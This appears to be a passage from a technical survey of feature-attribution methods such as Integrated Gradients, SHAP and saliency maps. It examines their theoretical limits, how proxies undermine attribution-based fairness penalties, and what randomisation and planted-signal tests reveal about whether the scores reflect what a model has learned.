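$$f(a, x) = 0.5 + a(x - 0.5)$$

Everyone in group 0 has a 0.5 probability of getting the loan. In group 1, applicants with a guarantor always get it and those without one never do. Suppose we explain the score of a group 1 applicant with a guarantor, using a baseline of (0, 0), which is a group 0 applicant without one. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the applicant, the slope of the probability with respect to group membership $a$ is $\alpha - 0.5$. This slope rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and averages zero, so Integrated Gradients gives group membership a score of zero. The baseline Shapley value is also zero, because changing $a$ before the guarantor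 feature $x$ lowers the probability by 0.5 and changing it afterwards raises it by 0.5.

But switching this applicant's group would halve the probability of approval. Occlusion, the crudest of the methods, correctly gives 0.5 because it changes $a$ and leaves the guarantor in place.

Integrated Gradients does give −0.5 to group 1 applicants without a guarantor, so a penalty summed over all applicants would still be nonzero. But even a zero score for *everyone* would not prove that a model ignores a feature, at least with interventional SHAP, which replaces absent features with values drawn from the whole population. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* with a counterexample in which the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The function clearly varies with both features, but the first feature's score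 is zero at every point on the ring. To compute the scores, SHAP evaluates the function at combinations of feature values that lie off the ring, and the function's values there can offset its behaviour on the ring.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's score is zero for every combination of the values that each feature can take on its own, including combinations that don't occur in the data, then the function does not depend on that feature at any of those combinations. So when a table contains every possible combination, a score of zero for everyone in it does establish that the model makes no direct use of the protected feature.

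Real scores are small rather than zero, and here the guarantee weakens quickly. Let $d$ be the number of features, and let the model's output lie between 0 and 1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every combination can occur, and suppose the average absolute score is then at most $\varepsilon$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

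$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - g)^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where the average is over the shuffled distribution. With ten features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical difference of about 0.3 in a probability. At 0.0025 it guarantees nothing, because a constant prediction of 0.5 is always within a mean squared distance of 0.25. This is an upper bound, and the real difference may be much smaller, but a developer who wants proof needs extremely low scores.

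### What the impossibility theorems prove

The best-known negative result is in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). It applies to any method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. The result also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

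Suppose that someone sees the scores for one input and wants to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near that input, for instance that the output is sensitive to a feature or that it is not. Take any rule for deciding from the scores. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when the behaviour is present, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour's absence, each measured on the worst model in the class. The theorem is that

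$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Someone who tosses a coin instead of using the scores achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

A feature can get a score of zero and still influence the model's output, even when it is the only relevant feature. Let $t$ be a person's age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the baseline be 0. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that if a model uses only age, any method that is complete and gives unused features a score of zero must give age a score of $f(t) - f(0)$. This score depends only on the model's outputs at the baseline and at the person's age, not on its outputs in between. If $f(t) = 4t(1 - t)$, the oldest person gets a score of zero, as they would from a model that ignored age. But the curve has a slope of −4 at that person's age, and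 someone halfway along the scale gets the maximum output of 1. More generally, a flexible model can match any two required outputs at the baseline and the person's age while rising, falling or staying flat near that age.

The theorem's threat to fairness constraints has limits. It shows what some models in a class can do, but not that training tends to produce such models. It does not cover linear models, whose weights completely describe their behaviour, or features with only a few possible values. If a model's only input is a two-valued gender column, the score $f(1) - f(0)$ fully describes how the output depends on gender. Scores for two-valued features can still mislead, as the guarantor example shows, but the cause there is an interaction between features. The theorem is a greater concern for age than for gender. Identity words fall in between, since their embeddings are continuous but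 only a limited number of points correspond to real words.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. This is easy for a protected feature with only a handful of values, because the developer can substitute each value in turn and record the outputs.

Günther and colleagues extend the negative results and describe when explanations start to help. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be, measured by how well functions in that set can fit random labels. A gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but it becomes informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but it becomes informative when the tree is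 known to be shallow. An explanation can also become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a region around the input. These results concern one explanation at one point, so they are a bigger obstacle for an outside auditor than for a developer training with a penalty, who has the model's weights and computes scores for every training example.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead blame the axioms. They prove that for a smooth model, any method that is complete, linear and gives unused features a score of zero must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the size of this remainder. They therefore propose keeping only the linearity axiom and building scores up from very simple functions. For two features that each run from 0 to 1, one version of their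 method scores each feature by averaging the model's output over the other. This may be reasonable as an explanation, but it would make a poor penalty. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the unused feature $x_2$ gets a score of 0.5 for everyone, so training would penalize an influence that does not exist.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility, which affects even very simple functions when they contain one group of correlated features. To avoid this, it attributes predictions to groups of features instead of single ones. Correlation is also the main difficulty for fairness constraints, and it arises even when the scores are undisputed.

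### When the score is right and the gap remains

Suppose that an outcome depends equally on a protected attribute $a$ and another feature $x$, so that $y = x + a$. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A developer fits the linear model $\hat{y} = w_x x + w_a a$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat{y})^2\big] + \lambda w_a^2$$

The extra term is an attribution penalty. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $w_a$. Integrated Gradients gives $w_a a$ when its baseline is the average person, and interventional SHAP gives the same score, according to a formula in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). The average square of $w_a a$ is $w_a^2$, so all three methods give the same penalty, and they all describe the model perfectly.

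As the penalty reduces $w_a$, the other weight grows to compensate. For a given $w_a$, the best value of $w_x$ is

$$w_x = 1 + 0.8(1 - w_a) = 1.8 - 0.8w_a$$

because $x$ can stand in for most of what the model loses. The error that remains is $0.36(1 - w_a)^2$, where $0.36 = 1 - 0.8^2$ is the share of the variance of $a$ that $x$ can't predict. Minimising this error plus $\lambda w_a^2$ gives

$$w_a = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + \lambda}$$

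The covariance between the prediction and the protected attribute is $0.8w_x + w_a$, which simplifies to $1.44 + 0.36w_a$.

| $\lambda$ | $w_a$ | $w_x$ | Covariance of prediction with $a$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| 3.6 | 0.09 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Without limit | 0 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 0.36 |

Reducing the protected feature's score to zero lowers the covariance by only a fifth. If $a$ is +1 for one half of the population and −1 for the other, the gap between the groups' average predictions is twice the covariance, so the gap falls from 3.6 to 2.88. Deleting the $a$ term from the original model without retraining would have lowered the covariance to 0.8, but retraining raised the weight on $x$, which added 0.64 back.

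If the correlation is a positive $\rho$ instead of 0.8, the covariance falls from $1 + \rho$ to $\rho(1 + \rho)$, so a fraction $\rho$ of it remains. At a correlation of 0.2, a perfect penalty would remove four-fifths of the covariance. The same method can therefore work well on one dataset and do little on another, depending on how good the proxies are.

The most accurate linear model whose predictions have no covariance with $a$ is $\hat{y} = x - 0.8a$. It uses the protected attribute to subtract the part of $x$ that $a$ predicts. The attribution on $a$ is therefore far from zero, and penalising it would move the model away from equal average predictions. The model predicts poorly, with a mean squared error of 3.24 when the variance of $y$ is 3.6. People may reasonably disagree about whether equal averages are the right goal here, because the attribute does affect the outcome in this example.

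Stronger correlation makes the scores unstable. At a correlation of 0.99, the models with $w_a = 1$ and $w_a = 0$ differ in mean squared error by only 0.02, while the variance of $y$ is 3.98. Their covariances with $a$ are 1.99 and 1.97, so they treat the groups almost identically. One model relies heavily on the protected feature and the other ignores it, but small differences in training could determine which one a developer gets.

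Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove more generally in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated and interchangeable, no ranking of features from a single model can at once reflect that model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and order every pair of features. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are collinear.

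Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models, so that interchangeable features tie. The averages are a more stable guide to what the data support. But a bank uses one model, and the unstable score may be accurate for that model. The score changes on retraining because the model changes.

### Two versions of SHAP and one approval gap

Proxies are also the source of a long dispute about what SHAP should measure. Let $x_S$ be the values of the features in the set $S$ and $X_{\bar{S}}$ the rest, treated as random. The two versions of the value function are

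$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Interventional SHAP draws the absent features from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws them from people who have the same values for the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

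Imagine a bank that approves everyone with postcode $p = 1$ and refuses everyone else. There are two groups of equal size. In group 1, 90% of people have $p = 1$, and in group 0, 20% do. The overall approval rate is 55%. For a person in group 1 with $p = 1$, the values are:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Group known | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Postcode known | 1 | 1 |
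| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of group** | 0 | 0.175 |
| **Score of postcode** | 0.45 | 0.275 |

For a member of group 1, learning the group first raises the conditional value by 0.35, from 0.55 to 0.90, while learning it after the postcode adds nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two changes, so group membership gets a score of 0.175 for every member of group 1 and −0.175 for every member of group 0. It thus assigns half of the approval gap to the group and half to the postcode, whereas interventional SHAP assigns nothing to the group. The gap is 70 percentage points in either case, because the choice of SHAP version does not change any decisions.

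Janzing and colleagues think the interventional zero is correct. In their more extreme example, the model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. When both features are 1, conditional SHAP gives the unused $x_2$ a score of 0.25. They think a score for an algorithm's input should describe what happens when someone changes that input, and changing $x_2$ doesn't change the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but used the interventional calculation as an approximation because conditional expectations are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right definition.

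The interventional version has its own drawback because it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists this as a major difference between the versions and proposes a decomposition that unifies them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as controversial.

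Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and their experiments support this. In one, they trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, then reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features with interventional SHAP than with conditional SHAP. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of those 40 genes because it shared credit among correlated genes.

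In their test most relevant to fairness, Chen and colleagues used health survey data to train a linear model to predict deaths, without giving it people's body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same technique could reveal when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. They add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies for an excluded feature.

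A penalty on conditional SHAP could solve the proxy problem in the postcode example. For any model that uses only the postcode, the score of group membership is plus or minus a quarter of the approval gap, so it is zero only when the gap is zero. But a developer who has group labels can measure and penalise the approval gap without computing SHAP. The conditional penalty would also discourage every use of a correlated input, including legitimate ones. In the linear example above, $a$ has a conditional score of $0.4w_x a$ even when the model puts no weight on it, and this score disappears only if the weight on $x$ is zero too. The model $\hat{y} = x - 0.8a$ has no gap in average predictions, but most people would still get a nonzero score for $a$.

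### What the data cannot settle

The figures of 90% and 20% show how postcodes differ between groups, but not why. Popoola and Sheppard make a broader argument from this limitation. They define a fair explanation as one whose distribution is the same across groups for people who are alike in every task-relevant respect. Checking this requires knowing what explanation a person would have received as a member of another group, but the data show each person in only one group. They therefore argue that the fairness of explanations is not identifiable from observational data, meaning that no amount of such data can determine it without causal assumptions. An investigator would need to construct counterfactual people, match similar people across groups, or know how the protected attribute affects the other features.

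They also make the stronger claim that no method which sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Their proof sketch relies on a model that behaves fairly on the inputs the explanation method tries and unfairly on the people it judges. Such models are a serious worry for an auditor whose queries look different from real applications, but less so for a developer, who can inspect the weights and run the model on real applications.

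Some measurements don't require causal assumptions. As Janzing and colleagues observe, we already know that a model's inputs cause its output. A developer can therefore measure the group column's direct influence by changing it and rerunning the model, without any theory of how groups come to live in different places. Calculating approval rates takes only decisions and group labels. But we can't tell from the data alone how much of a difference between groups the protected attribute causes through its effect on other features.

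*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a way to measure this for users who can supply the causal knowledge. It replaces conditioning on a feature with an intervention that also changes whatever the feature causes, and it divides the resulting effect into direct and indirect parts. For the applicant in group 1 with $p = 1$, if group membership influences where people live, setting the group to 1 raises the expected approval rate from 0.55 to 0.90. The causal score of group membership is then 0.175, all of it indirect. If instead some earlier circumstance determines both group and postcode, setting the group changes nobody's postcode and the score is 0. The data and the model are compatible with both explanations. Knowing which is right might matter a great deal for deciding whether the bank's use of postcodes is acceptable, but the approval gap will stay at 70 points until the bank changes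 how its model uses the postcode.

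## Do attribution scores change when the model is replaced by a random one?

The theorems about misleading scores concern models that could exist, so they don't show how the scores behave on networks that people have trained. One way to find out that takes little compute is a **randomisation test**, which means destroying what a network has learned and computing the scores again. If the scores stay the same, they cannot have described what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known tests of this kind. These tests used image classifiers, where the scores of all the pixels together form a picture called a saliency map.

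Researchers had often judged such maps by eye, but a map that outlines a bird can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if it only traces edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained network with the output of an edge detector, software that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output.

### Replacing the weights

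Adebayo and colleagues mainly studied Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs. They also used a small convolutional network and a plain multilayer network, which classified handwritten digits (about 99% of them correctly) and pictures of clothes. They randomised the networks in two ways. In the cascading version, they first replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. They then randomised each layer below in turn, down to the input, without restoring the layers above. This took 17 steps for Inception. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

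The tests covered the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and three methods made for images. **Guided Backpropagation** computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass. **GradCAM** weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse picture of the regions that support a class. **Guided GradCAM** multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps together.

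They used four measures to compare maps from the trained and randomised networks. Two were rank correlations, one between the signed scores and one between their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. All four gave values close to zero when a map was compared with random noise.

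Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed along with the weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed. GradCAM's pass depends on measures other than SSIM, since on Inception its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. In one example, where the network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from one with completely random weights.

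"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" originally described Guided Backpropagation as completely unaffected by randomisation, but Adebayo and colleagues later corrected this. The map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts it. Even then, the map looks much like the input image.

Integrated Gradients fails the test when the comparison ignores the signs of the scores, but does as well as the gradient when it keeps them. For both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the main example stayed visible after many randomization steps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception, the signed results for these two methods matched those for plain gradients.

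### Shuffling the labels

The second test randomises the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained the smaller networks until they got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising individual images, and on new images it does no better than chance. They compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps did not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

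Plain gradients changed substantially, and GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation looked different but still gave positive scores across most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for an explanation of a properly trained network.

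The visible digit is weaker evidence against a method than it seems, though. A network that has memorised images of white digits on a black background can only tell them apart by the digits, so a faithful map would also cover the digit, but probably with different parts of it counting for and against the label.

### Why the input shows through

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both multiply by the pixel's value, so they give a black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network computes. To see how much this multiplication matters, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by random vectors instead of gradients. The input dominated the product, even when the random vectors changed drastically.

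A small calculation shows why the measures disagree. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients, which are as often positive as negative. In both resulting maps, the black pixels tie for last place in absolute value, and the white pixels rank above them in an order that is unrelated between the maps. The rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.98, although the maps have only the image in common. With signs, the white pixels fall at random above or below the black ones, and the correlation is 0.

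The same thing can happen with tabular data, where Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of zero for anyone whose value for that feature equals the baseline value, even if the model is random.

Edges appear for a different reason, which affects plain gradients too. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that slides a single random 3×3 filter $w$ over an image, passes each result through a ReLU unit and adds everything up. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

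$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is on and 0 if it is off. Where brightness is uniform, all nine units are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient is different there. The map therefore traces the outlines of objects even though the network has learned nothing. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

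### Did the test treat the methods fairly?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that attribution maps from a trained and a random network may agree because of the task, rather than because the method ignores the model. For example, a random network might highlight the digit in an image because the image contains nothing else, and a trained network should highlight the digit too. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld propose varying the task to address this.

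In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network was clearly different from a random network's map. In a second experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted the object that mattered for the task. The third experiment used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. After training, both methods highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network covered both photographs.

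These results are example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They are less useful to someone who wants to apply the method to ordinary photographs, where its maps barely change when the model does. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass it on their tasks.

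Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a useless map can get an excellent result. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise every time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues illustrates this, since two maps of pure Gaussian noise had a similarity below 0.002 on all four measures. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that they did so well.

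A good method can also do badly on this test, because randomising a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, random weights above them cannot make the output depend on the grass, so a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and have no weights to randomise. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar too.

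Strongly active units also tend to contribute more than weakly active ones when the weights above them are random. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, with such weights, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive total. These arguments mostly concern partly randomised networks and are weaker when every layer is random.

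Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a direct measure of faithfulness. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image one after another and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this measure, although it did worse than them in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that blurring produces unrealistic images and that the result depends on how the images are altered. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the scores, and not to rank the methods that pass.

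They side with Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, whose reply found that the method passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. That seems right, because a negative score means that a feature lowered the output. But a display or penalty that uses only absolute values discards the part of the scores that responded to randomisation.

### From pixels to words

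The fairness penalties described above mostly act on text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascading test on a BERT model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, and compared the results with those for Inception. They computed Integrated Gradients both with and without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

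On photographs, the maps made with the multiplication kept the structure of the image, while those made without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards and had an SSIM almost half as high. On text, both versions changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, and their median similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Shuffling the labels also changed which words got high scores.

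Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Word embeddings have no counterpart to the shapes in a photograph, and a word's score is a sum over the coordinates of its embedding. In a random network, the positive and negative terms in that sum tend to cancel out, which leaves little of the input's pattern.

The contrast between images and text is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the main comparison used different measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied only one measure to both, signed rank correlation, and it fell to about zero for images as well as text after the first layer was randomised. The text results varied more around zero, and they checked only ten examples of each kind. A safer reading is that Integrated Gradients depends on the weights in both settings, and that summing over an embedding removes most of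 the leftover pattern that misled people looking at images.

Some of the change in the image scores may come from numerical error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which is how badly the scores predict changes in the output when someone perturbs the input. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, infidelity rose from 2.8 to about 12.7 million on Inception partway through the randomisation, but stayed near zero on BERT. They think random weights made Inception's output less smooth, so a sum over a limited number of points no longer approximated the integral well.

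The cancellation matters for penalties too, because it happens in Liu and Avci's sums but not in the norms that Wang and colleagues use. If a random network's gradients are independent numbers of similar size, and each word has 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT, the L2 norm of gradient times input will typically be within about 5% of a fixed multiple of the embedding's length. Two unrelated random networks would then rank the words in nearly the same order, from the longest embedding to the shortest. Real gradients differ in size from word to word, which weakens the effect, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues did not test norms. But if a penalty uses norms, the input could dominate the scores for text, as Adebayo and colleagues found it did for images.

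### Recent tests on transformers

Most of the original experiments used convolutional networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the cascading test on two such networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after the last randomisation step.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
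|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| DeepLift | 0.22 | 0.22 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0 (the map is constant) | 0.13 |
| GradCAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Attention rollout | not tested | not tested | 0.12 |

Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Integrated Gradients again keeps more of its pattern than plain gradients do, but a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 is modest for a measure that ignores signs. Some of that correlation may come from parts of the networks that kept their trained weights, including the transformer's projections that determine which image patches attend to which.

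The choice of similarity measure can greatly affect the result. For KernelSHAP on VGG-16, the rank correlation was only 0.08, but a measure of edge directions gave 0.87. KernelSHAP had divided each photograph into segments that follow the visible outlines and given every pixel in a segment the same score, so the segment borders were in the same places for the trained and randomised networks, even when the scores inside them were unrelated. On ResNet-50, the randomised network's output no longer depended on the segments at all, and KernelSHAP correctly gave a constant map. A text model that treats each word as a feature has no segment borders, so this particular problem should not arise.

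*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a smaller test, with 28 images and another vision transformer. After full randomisation, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.09 with its original scores, and attention rollout had 0.16. Their top tenth of patches overlapped with the originals by 23% and 26% respectively, compared with the 10% expected by chance. RISE, which scores regions by masking random parts of the image, had an overlap at chance level but a cosine similarity of 0.999. Smooth, low-contrast maps have a high cosine similarity whatever they show, so a study that reported only cosine similarity would have concluded that RISE fails the test, although it passes when patches are compared by rank.

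Some newer networks produce saliency maps as part of their computation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to one of these, HiT, and finds that its maps change strongly. The test has become a routine requirement for new methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as a condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy.

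### What a pass means for a fairness penalty

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which failed most clearly, do not appear in any of the fairness penalties described earlier.

| Method | Result of randomisation tests | Used in those fairness penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes strongly | Yes, by Wang and colleagues |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, but much of the pattern in absolute values survives on images | Yes, by Wang and colleagues |
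| Integrated Gradients | The same on images; word scores on BERT change strongly | Yes, by Liu and Avci and by Wang and colleagues |
| SHAP | Ranking mostly changes for KernelSHAP, but segment borders survive on images | Yes, by Hickey and colleagues |
| Attention | Ranking mostly changes for attention rollout on vision transformers | Yes, as plain attention weights, by Wang and colleagues |
| Occlusion | Ranking changes for RISE, a related method | Yes, by Kennedy and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues |
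| GradCAM | Changes on most measures | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | Barely changes until the lower layers are random | No |
| Guided GradCAM | Barely changes | No |

Most of the evidence in the table comes from images, and none of it concerns identity words specifically. The tests also ignore the size of the scores. Rank correlation depends only on their order, and Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Suppose the three words of "I am gay" get scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.80 for a trained classifier and 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0080 for a random one. After rescaling, the two sets are identical and the method fails the test. But a squared penalty on the last word's score would correctly be 10,000 times smaller for the random classifier.

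Training with a penalty on an attribution score partly tests whether the score depends on the model's weights. If the score did not depend on them, $\nabla_\theta a_i$ would be zero, and the penalty would only add a constant to the loss, without affecting training. Liu and Avci drove the average score of "gay" to zero, which shows that their score responds to the weights. Neither this test nor replacing the model with a random one shows whether a score responds to the weights that need correcting. For example, a penalty on Guided Backpropagation would act mainly on the lower layers, because the pattern of its scores hardly depends on the higher layers. The penalty might therefore do little to correct a link between "gay" and "toxic" in the layers near the output.

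Sarpong and Commey therefore call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A method could pass them and still always be wrong. For example, if the occlusion score for each word in a sentence were moved to the next word, the scores would change whenever the model changed, but they would always be attached to the wrong words. Real methods can have a milder form of this problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) found that pretraining made explanations depend more on a network's learned weights, but did not consistently make them better at picking out the regions that people had marked as relevant.

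Plain gradients do best in these tests, but they can be badly wrong about a protected feature. In the earlier example of a steep step between two groups, the gradient misses nearly all of the effect of switching someone's group. It still passes the test easily, because replacing the steepness with a random value such as 1 changes the gradient greatly.

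## Do the scores find the features that a model really uses?

Attribution scores can change whenever a model's weights change and still point to the wrong feature. To check them, researchers need independent knowledge of what the model uses. They can plant a feature in the training data and confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, or they can remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much worse a model does without them. Some popular methods have done poorly on each kind of test, although a method that fails one test sometimes does well on another.

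### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three sets of images: X-rays of hands, which models sorted into five age groups; X-rays of knees, which models graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. (Adebayo also led the randomisation study.) In each experiment, the researchers added a signal (a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

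They then verified that the models had learned to rely on the signal. They added the signal to images that a model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class paired with the signal. If more than 85% moved, they classed the model as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% moved, for every class and all three signals, they classed it as normal.

The study tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. For a model that relies on the tag, the ideal map would highlight only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled this ideal, using the structural similarity index (SSIM) from the randomisation tests. They treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They also computed maps of tagged images for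 the normal models, where a resemblance to the ideal is a false alarm.

| Method | Hands: uses tag | Hands: normal | Knees: uses tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

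The methods highlight the tag when a model relies on it, but they also highlight it when the model doesn't, often to a similar degree. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal more closely for the normal models than for the models that relied on the tag. Integrated Gradients separated the two kinds of model fairly well on hands, with a gap of 0.21, but hardly at all on dogs, where the gap was 0.02. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag when models relied on it, but it also highlighted the tag most strongly when they didn't.

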